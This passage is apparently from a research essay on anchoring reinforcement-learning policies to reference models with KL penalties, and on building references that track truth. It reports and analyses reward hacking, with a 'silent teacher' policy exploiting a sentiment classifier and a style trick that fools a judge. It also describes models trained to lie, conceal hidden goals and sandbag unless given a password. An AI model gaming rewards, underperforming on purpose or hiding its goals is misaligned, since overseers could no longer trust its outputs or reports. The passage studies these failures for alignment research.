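Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real model by training a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight language model trained only to predict text, played the student and also served as the teacher's reference. A small classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward.

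A constant penalty per token didn't work. Once the policy found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning anything. The researchers therefore built a limit into the policy itself, so that its total divergence over a conversation of 256 tokens could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, which gave a reliable reward of 0.5. The policy also changed from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies and so for more reward. With 10 nats, it could neither change the spacing nor stay completely silent, but it used almost all of the allowed divergence to move in that direction. Most of the divergence came in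 the first few replies. After several empty turns, Mixtral also predicted more of them, so staying silent added very little.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts, and usually preferred the policy that had moved less:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat policy | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat policy | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
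| 10-nat policy against 20-nat policy | 10-nat policy, 82.3% | 10-nat policy, 85.7% |

A divergence limit of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the reference does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 includes a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, Mixtral overestimated how often people behave like this, and the policy exploited the error. The inequality that Moya and colleagues use to limit a policy's errors sets no limit here, because it allows any change once the divergence reaches 2 nats.

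The experiment also suggests that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the average per token. Twenty nats over 256 tokens is only 0.08 nats per token. When the researchers doubled the conversation's length and kept the total the same, the average fell by half, but the teacher's empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. In long agent runs, a small average can add up to a very large total. An agent that averages 0.01 nats per token over 100,000 tokens has a total divergence of 1,000 nats, enough for fifty switches at 20 nats each.

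These results support the theorem only in part. Mixtral is not a Solomonoff predictor, although its training also rewards accurate prediction. In the theorem, the policy's new behaviour is simple because "maximise the reward" is a short instruction. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward, so the experiment doesn't test that step. The experiment was also small, with one base model, one artificial reward and six usable runs. The researchers discarded a seventh run because the policy had learned too little.

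A more important limit for the question of honesty is that silence is bad behaviour but not a false statement. The teacher had no fact to report or conceal. People do write pleasing falsehoods, so a policy might be able to switch to a steady pattern of them while staying just as close to its reference, but nobody tested this.

### Reward over-optimisation

Researchers had already measured how a policy gets worse as it is trained on a flawed reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of collecting human judgements by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters to represent what people really want. They used it to label comparisons between answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained policies to score well with the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

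The true score rose at first and later fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, this formula fitted the results of reinforcement learning well:

true reward = *d* (*a* − *b* log *d*)

Here *a* and *b* depend on the reward model that the policy learns from. The true score peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) and then declines, although the policy's measured reward keeps rising. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so policies could move further before their true score fell.

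Policies trained with and without a KL penalty had the same true score at any given divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also found that the same divergence can represent very different amounts of optimisation. A developer can improve answers without further training by drawing *n* of them from the original model and keeping the one with the highest score. The divergence of this method is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so keeping the best of 60,000 answers produces a divergence of only 10 nats. Reinforcement learning diverged much more for similar gains. Gao and colleagues warned that a very small but well-aimed change could substantially alter a policy's behaviour with little KL divergence, as later happened with the silent teacher. A commenter on a LessWrong post about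 the paper by Cohen and colleagues compared the silent teacher result to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes chosen to fool a classifier.

The pattern has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much divergence a given amount of preference data can justify. In their theory, and in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as:

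√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

*M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the limit on KL divergence in nats. Increasing *M* from a thousand to a million doubles log *M*, which justifies only about twice the divergence and raises the gain by about 40%. More preference data therefore relaxes the limit slowly, as more behavioural data does in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, although the two results rest on different arguments.

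None of this measures the effect of shared misconceptions. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, the model that defines true quality also supplies the labels, so a false belief built into it would count as correct. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their set-up leaves out is the gap between labels and what people intend. Limiting divergence doesn't remove that gap either. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls such a limit a last-resort hedge, because the policy still maximises the same faulty reward over a smaller set of options.

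### What developers now do with the reference

All these results assume a fixed reference, but many recent methods for training reasoning models don't have one. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, dropped the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway. Its reward came from checking final answers against known ones. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also sets the penalty to zero, for agents that use tools over many turns. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, left out the reference because two processors didn't have enough memory to hold both it and the policy.

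*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) goes further and removes the penalty from every stage of reinforcement learning, including the one researchers introduced it for, in which a learned model of human preferences supplies the reward. If the penalty only does what early stopping would do, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, removing it may do little harm as long as the developer stops training in time.

Other developers keep the penalty but replace the reference during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a β of only 0.001 and a new reference every 400 steps, taken from the latest policy. R1-Zero, an experimental version trained for 10,400 steps, would have gone through 26 references. It also skipped supervised fine-tuning, so even its first reference had not learned from labellers' answers in the usual way. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that, without such resets, the penalty can come to dominate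 the objective as training continues, until the policy hardly changes. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a moving reference prevents a sudden collapse while the model learns to give shorter answers. The final stage of *BIRD-RL* (2026), which trains agents to work with databases, uses the policy from the previous stage as its reference.

Some penalties serve purposes largely unrelated to human behaviour. The experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalise moving away from the policy that generated the latest batch of answers, and without this penalty a standard algorithm collapsed when rewards were rare. The penalty limits how fast a policy changes but not how far it can eventually move. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) describes a penalty that is stronger for unlikely tokens in failed attempts, to keep the model's output from losing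 variety too soon. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 computes exact KL divergences from teacher models, so the model moves towards the teachers.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. DeepSeek-R1's training limited learned preference rewards more than checkable ones. Its second stage lasted 1,700 steps but used preference rewards only in the last 400, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

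With these choices, an anchor trained on human labels constrains the policy only weakly. At a β of 0.001, a reward difference of 1 offsets about 1,000 nats, though this is only a rough guide because DeepSeek's algorithm rescales rewards. Resetting the reference weakens the anchor further because more rounds act like a smaller β, a rule that *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) also derives. If each of R1-Zero's 26 rounds had reached its optimum, the effective β would have been about 0.00004.

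Resetting the reference can also hide how far a policy has moved. Suppose that the first reference gives some behaviour a probability of two in a billion, so a policy that always did it would be 20 nats away, and that the developer allows 10 nats per round. In the first round, the policy can raise the probability to about 53%. The developer then makes this policy the new reference, and a policy that always does the behaviour is only 0.6 nats from it. Neither round exceeds its limit, and the two divergences add up to less than 11 nats, but the final policy is 20 nats from the first reference. This can happen because the divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, which matters for a chain of references as well as for a predictor and a person.

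A light or moving anchor does less than a strong, fixed one to preserve labellers' misconceptions, but it also does less to preserve the honesty of an honest reference. If training on mathematics made a policy less honest about other subjects, a fixed reference would pull it back, but a reference copied from the latest policy would preserve the change.

### One switch or many corrections

Critics of anchoring also worry that a penalty strong enough to matter will prevent a policy from doing anything better than people can. One reader of the LessWrong post wrote that the plan works "right up until" someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that people can often recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept that any KL limit that excludes radically inhuman behaviour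 may also restrict what a superhuman system can achieve. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the general dilemma that a strong penalty limits the policy to the quality of its reference, while a weak one lets it exploit the reward.

A penalty can be too weak and too strong at once, because it penalises a change according to the probability the reference assigns to it, not according to how large or harmful the change is. A behaviour that the reference continues once it has begun adds to the penalty only at the start, while unrelated corrections each add to it separately.

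Suppose a policy writes a report containing 100 separate claims, and labellers are as wrong about each as they are about the Great Wall, so the reference gets each claim right only 5% of the time. Making one claim reliably true then moves the policy 3.0 nats from the reference, and making all 100 true moves it 300. Suppose also that the judge accepts every claim in a report written in a certain style. The reference uses that style with a probability of two in a billion, so always using it moves the policy 20 nats, however long the report is. Under a limit of 20 nats per report, the policy could use the style every time. If it used the same 20 nats to improve accuracy, it could raise the share of true claims only to about 24%.

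With a KL penalty in place of a fixed limit, the outcome depends on β. In the table, the score is the share of claims that the judge accepts, and the judge accepts only true claims unless the policy uses the trick:

| β | Policy uses the trick | True claims in reports without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 5.5% |
| 0.05 | 25% | 6.0% |
| 0.02 | Almost always | 8.0% |
| 0.01 | Almost always | 12.5% |
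| 0.001 | Almost always | 99.9% |

No value of β produces reports that are both honest and accurate. A β of 0.1 suppresses the trick but keeps the policy almost as inaccurate as its labellers. At 0.02, the penalty no longer prevents the trick, yet a report written without the trick would still get 92% of its claims wrong. At 0.001, honest reports would be accurate, but the policy would hardly ever write one, because the trick earns the same score with 280 nats less divergence from the reference.

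If the judge were harder to fool, so that the trick received a reward of only 0.6 instead of 1, truthful reports would become more likely than the trick at a β below about 0.0014. The developer would then want a light penalty, and would depend on the judge to score the trick below truthful reports.

The example also assumes that the reference treats the 100 claims as unrelated. If it has learned instead that some labellers are experts, telling the truth is a single pattern too, and the whole truthful report can move the policy as little as 3.0 nats from the reference, much less than the trick does. So the outcome depends on whether the reference has learned truthfulness as one way of answering or only what people say about each topic.

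The theorem suggests why truthful answering may be hard to learn from mistaken labels. A policy can switch to a new behaviour after an unprecedented event and stay close to its reference, because no data has counted against the switch. But each time labellers confidently repeat a misconception, the predictor assigns a lower probability to their answering truthfully. On topics where no label has contradicted the truth, a switch to truthful answers might keep the policy as close to its reference as a switch to any other simple pattern. The policy would then make whichever switch earned more reward. If the judge shared the labellers' beliefs, that would often mean telling the judge what they already believed.

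## Ways to build a reference that tracks the truth

Developers could build a reference that answers truthfully in general by correcting the labels, discarding the doubtful ones or relying less on labels. They could also train an existing model to output what it represents as true, or make the reference more careful about behaviour it can't rule out. Researchers have studied each method separately, but have not used the resulting models to anchor a stronger policy.

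### Re-checking the labels that matter most

One approach is to penalise an answer only when a person is sure it is wrong, with AI critics raising caveats. This still requires extreme care over every label, which might cost too much, so Christiano and colleagues also suggested finding the few labels that do the most damage and re-checking only those.

*Influence functions* use the gradient of the loss to estimate how a model's answers would change if a particular training example were missing. If the developer has some questions on which a human simulator and an honest reporter would disagree, influence functions can show which labels push the reporter toward each kind of answer. The developer then discards the most influential labels or asks someone to redo them more carefully.

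In the earlier count of 10,000 labels, 100 predictable errors gave the human simulator an advantage of about 808 bits. If re-checking corrected 80 of them, the advantage would fall to about 208 bits. Training would then favour the direct translator if the simulator took, say, 300 more bits to specify. But if both were equally simple, even one remaining error would favour the simulator. So the method depends on training already favouring honest answers to some degree. Christiano and colleagues think developers would be in a very good position if it did.

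The person who re-checks a label also has to be able to find the right answer. Anyone can look up or calculate the answer for the Great Wall claim, but no one can find it when every expert shares the same mistake.

Christiano and colleagues recommended that a developer who suddenly had to make a powerful system safe should train many reporters, with different labellers and regularisers, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training but fails elsewhere has probably learned to imitate people, so an alarming answer that people would not have given deserves attention even if only one reporter gives it. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another. Christiano and colleagues also expected the approach to fail for models large enough to have learned to do their own optimisation.

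### Choosing which labels to trust

If nobody can re-check the labels, a developer can try to train on the ones most likely to be right. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) tests this on labels from small language models. Its *trust function* is a small neural network that estimates the probability that a label is correct. Its input is the labelling model's activations at the end of the answer, because these may contain signs of an error that the answer does not show.

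The researchers trained the trust function on questions with known answers, then used it to score labels on new questions. They kept the highest-scoring labels and trained a larger model, the student, on them. In mathematics, the labels served as the reward for reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of test questions that each model answered correctly. "Unfiltered" means the same number of labels, chosen without the trust function.

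| Task | Labelling model | Student before training | Student, unfiltered labels | Student, trusted labels | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (OLMo2, 1B to 13B) | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge (Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B) | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics (Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B) | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles (OLMo2, 1B to 13B) | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
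| Chess puzzles (Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B) | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Trusted labels did significantly better than correct ones in five of 21 such comparisons, four of them in chess, and significantly worse in seven. The other nine showed no significant difference. When the researchers replaced the trusted labels with the official best moves for the same chess puzzles, the largest Qwen3 student's score fell only from 44.1% to 43.6%, so most of its advantage came from which puzzles the trust function selected. The selected puzzles were easier on average, but random puzzles of the same difficulty helped only the smaller students. When the researchers used each student to label data for the next, the largest student's score rose to 48.2%.

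In the general knowledge tests, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the correct answers to decide how many labels to keep, though not which ones. A developer without those answers could check a small sample from the new task. If *n* sampled labels score above some threshold and a share *r* of them are wrong, the true error rate above that threshold is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than:

*r* + √(log(1/δ) / 2*n*)

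With 500 labels and 95% confidence, the margin is about 5.5 percentage points. To keep errors below 10%, the developer would therefore need a sample error rate of at most 4.5%. In the researchers' test with a 10% limit, this rule kept 16.1% of the labels.

Trust functions transferred well between sets of multiple-choice questions, with an average AUROC of 0.92. But one trained on chess had an AUROC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, barely better than guessing. This suggests it had learned signs of error specific to chess rather than a general way to tell what is true.

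Human labels pose another difficulty because nobody can read a person's activations. A developer could instead use the activations of a model that has read the question and the person's answer, but the trust function would then be a truth probe, with the same risk of learning popular belief and the same need for training questions that people get wrong. A labeller who sincerely holds a misconception may also show no sign of doubt. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

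### Labels that predict one another

A more radical approach is to have the model label the data itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, published in 2025, proposed an algorithm called *internal coherence maximization* (ICM). It starts from a pretrained model and searches for labels that fit together well according to that model. For true-or-false labels, the score of a complete set is:

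score = α × Σ log *P*(label | question, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum is high if the model can predict each label after reading all the others. The contradictions are simple ones, such as calling two solutions to the same arithmetic problem correct when their final answers differ. Without the contradiction term, the search can give every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless. The number α sets the balance between the two terms.

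No computer could try every possible set of labels for thousands of examples, so the algorithm builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model considers most likely after reading the labelled ones. It can also pick an example it has already labelled, and so correct earlier mistakes.
3. If the new label contradicts others, it looks for the consistent combination with the best score.
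4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often when the fall is large and as the search goes on.

The developer then fine-tunes the model on the finished labels. With Llama models, this performed as well as fine-tuning on correct labels on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On Alpaca, where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies, it did better than training on human labels. The results were so good that the researchers suspected they had accidentally trained on the correct answers, so they removed the answers from the data file and ran the experiment again. One of them also replicated the findings with separate code.

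Another experiment used the task of telling whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, which models do much better than people. Human labellers were right 60% of the time on test examples and 53.8% on training examples. The algorithm reached 80%, as high as it did with correct labels. This is useful evidence for truthful references because the author's gender does not depend on what readers believe.

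In a larger experiment, the researchers used ICM to label 6,000 comparisons between chatbot replies and trained a first reward model on them. That model labelled the rest of a set of nearly 400,000 comparisons, which they used to train the final reward model, based on Claude 3 Haiku. The final model scored 75.0% on a standard benchmark for reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels. They then used each reward model to train a chatbot from the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The reward model behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the chatbot trained without human labels higher in 60% of comparisons. Both chatbots were much weaker than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on more data.

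Most of these results measure agreement with people's preferences, but TruthfulQA is about human misconceptions, so ICM should have done badly on it if it had found popular belief instead of truth. Its success with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model is therefore the best evidence here that truth can be the easier pattern to find. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it did somewhat worse than correct labels. However, the published answers may have been in the models' training data, and a question about a well-known myth may itself be a cue that the popular answer is wrong. An ordinary dataset with a few misconceptions scattered through it would be a harder test.

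ICM scores consistent sets of labels by how well the model predicts them, whether or not they are true. Suppose 100 questions have two consistent sets of labels, one with the true answers and one with the answers most people would give. If the model predicts each true label with a probability of 0.90 and each popular one with 0.95, the sums of log probabilities are −10.5 and −5.1, so ICM chooses the popular answers. A small difference in how predictable each label is can therefore determine which set ICM chooses.

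*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM, debate and related methods as forms of regularisation toward the pretrained model. On this account, labels with a high joint probability under the model are those that take the fewest bits to describe using it. The pretrained model is the best available guide because it closely approximates the process that generated its data. But people wrote most of that data, so the labels it makes probable may include common human mistakes.

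The algorithm can find only concepts that the model already associates with the task. Wen and colleagues tested this limit by asking it to pick the better of two poems, where the "right" choice was always the one that mentioned the sun. It did no better than guessing, since nothing in the task pointed to that preference. The algorithm also can't handle long documents, because many examples must fit into the model's context at once.

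### From easy questions to hard ones

A compromise is to use human labels only where people are very unlikely to be wrong, and hope that the model applies the same standard to harder questions. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalization*, and it was the first method Christiano and colleagues considered for the SmartVault. The trust functions used a version of it in mathematics, learning from one set of problems and then selecting labels on a harder set.

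Training on easy questions avoids most false labels, but the direct translator and the human simulator still do equally well on those questions. Whether the method works therefore depends on which of the two is more natural for the model to learn.

### When another feature is easier to find than truth

Canavan and colleagues argued that the usual benchmarks make unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods look better than they are, because the benchmarks contain similar numbers of true and false claims, have definite answers and lack any feature that stands out more than truth. They built datasets without these advantages and used them to test the methods on two Llama models.

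Some of the methods used examples in the prompt. Others, including *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), trained linear probes on activations. CCS needs no labels. It searches for a direction in the activations that gives confident and opposite scores to a claim followed by "Yes" and the same claim followed by "No". The easy-to-hard probe learned from labelled comparisons of numbers.

The researchers tested distracting features by giving the model two solutions to a mathematics problem and asking which was more correct. In one version, the prompt mentioned a professor's answer, which matched one of the solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and changing its tense changed them by less than 2.

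They also used political statements from a fact-checking website, with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exception was a method that combined many probes, but it did not help on a similar test with online comments, where most methods detected whether a comment was toxic even when the prompt asked whether it was sexually explicit.

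Unbalanced training data caused problems only in some cases. CCS worked as well or better when every mathematics solution in its training set was wrong, but significantly worse when every one was right. Another test was detecting malicious sequences of computer commands when the training data was 99% or 100% safe. The easy-to-hard probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the larger Llama model, since it never used the unbalanced data, but only 0.67 with the smaller one. No other method exceeded 0.75.

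Finally, they mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions. The researchers measured what share of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. That share would be 50% if a method treated both kinds of claim alike and close to 100% if it was confident only about the mathematics. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that one method marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

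Canavan and colleagues concluded that no method performed reliably on any of the three challenges. Combining several probes, or combining unsupervised and easy-to-hard training, helped only in some cases. Instead of ICM, they tested a similar method that uses less compute. It repeatedly relabels the examples in its own prompt, and its labels were about as accurate as ICM's in earlier work. They also left out methods that fine-tune the model, including the confidence loss from weak-to-strong experiments. The distracting-feature tests used only the 8-billion-parameter model, so truth might be easier to pick out with a larger model, as it was with ICM on TruthfulQA.

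They name human beliefs as one of the features that might stand out more than truth. There are good reasons to expect this. A pretrained model predicts what people write, and people write what they believe, so the model needs to represent those beliefs in detail. Beliefs also meet the conditions that unsupervised methods such as CCS look for. Someone who thinks the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will say "yes" to that claim and "no" to its opposite, so a direction that tracks popular belief satisfies CCS as well as one that tracks truth.

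But the experiments did not directly test whether these methods follow popular misconceptions. The professor stands in for people who hold a misconception, but is a single person whose answer appears in the prompt. A model picks up a shared misconception from its training data, so the prompt doesn't need to mention it. Political leaning is closer to a widely held belief, but the task was to detect which side a statement favoured, not whether people thought it was true. The results show that these methods can follow opinion instead of truth, but not how often they would follow a popular misconception.

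A failure of this kind could easily go unnoticed, because developers most need unsupervised methods on questions where they have no correct answers to measure accuracy against. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could therefore seem to work until it fails catastrophically.

### Training a model to be honest

If a model represents the truth but says something else, a developer can try to change how it answers without teaching it new facts. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study done at Anthropic, compares many ways of doing this. It counts any statement the model believes to be false as a lie, whether or not the model intends to deceive. By that definition, a human-belief predictor lies when it repeats a misconception it represents as false.

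They used five situations in which Claude models gave false answers:

- Claude gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seemed to want to cause harm.
- Instructions assigned Claude a role that put it under pressure to lie.
- Training had taught a model to follow encrypted instructions and deny that it was doing so.
- Training had given a model a hidden goal and taught it to conceal the goal.
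- Training had taught a model to solve mathematics problems badly unless the prompt contained a password.

The most effective training used conversations unrelated to these situations. In one example, a car-repair assistant has instructions to play down serious faults. When a user asks whether it has any deceptive instructions, the model is trained to answer honestly that it does. In other examples, the assistant admits that something it said earlier was false. The researchers produced these admissions by adding a temporary instruction to be honest.

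This raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding an honesty prompt raised it to 65%. Training on unrelated material, such as computer code or ordinary web text, had a clearly smaller effect, so forgetting earlier training does not fully explain the improvement. More complicated methods, including probes and changes to activations, did less well on average. When the researchers asked the models to judge whether their own statements were false, the average AUROC was 0.82 before any honesty training and 0.88 with the best method.

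The experimenters left correct answers from the test situations out of training because honesty matters most where people can't check the answers. A model that began answering mathematics problems correctly, for example, must have drawn on abilities it already had. The experiment thus shows that honesty learned on one kind of question can carry over to another kind that the training data doesn't cover.

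The experimenters needed the answers to score the results. They also chose cases where they had evidence that the model knew the truth, often because it answered correctly without pressure to lie. They could have done neither for a question that nobody can answer. A person who had read the car-repair instructions would make the same honest admission as the model, so a human simulator fits this training data as well as a direct translator does. The method may teach a model to stop concealing information it was given without teaching it to contradict people who are sincerely mistaken.

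The password experiment most closely resembles a reference trained on weaker labellers. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 3.7 to imitate the mathematics answers of the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 when the password was absent, and those of the stronger Claude Sonnet 4 when it was present. Without the password, the best honesty method recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance. This is encouraging, because the model had learned to answer like a weaker one but still gave better answers without seeing any correct ones. But training with the password had kept the better answers available, as Alice's prompts did in the quirky models, and an ordinary reference gets no such training.

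We can estimate how much such training might help an anchor. If a reference answered every question honestly with probability 0.27, a policy that was always honest would be 1.3 nats away from it per question. At 0.65, the distance would fall to 0.4 nats. A real model would probably be honest on some questions and almost never on others, so the penalty on particular topics could be much larger than these figures. For example, only 36% of answers were honest in the hidden-goal situation after honesty training.

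Wang and colleagues suggest that an honest version of a model could be useful for checking the original even if it lost some abilities or refused harmless fiction. These side effects would matter more in a reference, because the KL penalty would pass some of them on to the policy. They also proposed using an honest model's verdicts as a reward, but did not test whether the model would stay honest when a policy had an incentive to fool it.

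### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues addressed a different weakness of references. An ordinary predictor assigns a small probability to things a trusted person would never do, and a policy can exploit this. They proposed replacing the predictor with a more cautious imitator, based on earlier work by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda.

An ordinary Bayesian predictor averages the forecasts of all the models that might explain a person's behaviour, weighted by how plausible each one is. The cautious imitator keeps only a set of the most plausible models and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns to it. The results usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose that two equally plausible models describe how a guard would respond to an alarm:

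| Action | Model A | Model B | Ordinary predictor | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call a colleague | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Lock the door | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.425 | 0.35 |
| Disable the camera | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Ask for help | | | | 0.15 |

A policy that always disables the camera is 3.7 nats from the ordinary predictor, so a limit of 10 nats would allow it. The same policy is infinitely far from the cautious imitator, so no finite limit would allow it.

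The guarantee depends on the correct model of the person staying in the set. To decide which models to keep, the imitator ranks them by plausibility and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. If the correct model starts with weight *w* and α is less than δ*w*, it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. For any policy *π*, it follows that:

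KL(*π* ‖ cautious imitator) ≥ KL(*π* ‖ person)

So a limit on the policy's divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on its divergence from the person.

In return, the policy sometimes has to ask for help. If the plausible models disagree completely, the imitator gives every action a probability of zero, and the policy can't act on its own. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cube of the probability of asking for help has a finite sum over all time. Long waits between requests should eventually become normal, but the sum could still be very large. For example, if the correct model takes 1,000 bits to specify and the developer wants 99% confidence, α has to be below about 10^−303. The imitator would then have to consider a vast number of models, many of which would disagree at first.

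Nobody has a practical version. Exact computation is impossible, and Cohen and colleagues say how to approximate it is an open question. They think training several models and taking the lowest probability might be a step in the right direction. But they are reluctant to rely on this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every important possibility.

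A cautious imitator of mistaken people gives even less probability to truths they don't know, so caution does not make a reference truthful. Suppose that two plausible models of the labellers assign probabilities of 0.05 and 0.03 to the true answer about the Great Wall. The cautious imitator uses 0.03, which puts a policy that always tells the truth 3.5 nats from it, compared with 3.0 nats from a predictor that uses 0.05.

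The same rule could be more useful when the labels are perfect but the developer can't tell whether a model has learned to report the truth or to predict people. If both explanations remained in the set, the imitator would give a low probability to any answer on which they differed and refer the question to a person. This resembles the proposal to train many reporters and investigate any alarm. The rule would prevent a confident falsehood, but that person might share the popular belief, so the question would have to go to someone with better evidence.

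### Matching remedies to failures

Each method mainly addresses one of three problems: labels can be false, perfect labels fit both a model that reports the truth and one that predicts human belief, and a policy can exploit the reference it is anchored to.

| Method | Failure it addresses | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Re-checking influential labels | False labels | Nobody can find the right answer |
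| Trust functions | False labels | The labelling model's activations show no sign of the error, or the task changes |
| Internal coherence maximization | False labels | Popular belief is more predictable than truth |
| Training on easy questions | False labels | The model learns what people would say, which fits the same labels |
| Honesty fine-tuning | A tie between truth and belief, if the model learns to report what it represents | The training examples also fit a human simulator |
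| Cautious imitation | Exploitation of the anchor | The person it imitates is mistaken, or the models disagree too often |

The order of these methods also matters. Cautious imitation is useful only once the labels, or the people who provide them, are reliable, because otherwise it makes the policy copy their mistakes more closely. Honesty fine-tuning should probably come before a model has seen many false labels, or soon after, while the true answers are still recoverable.
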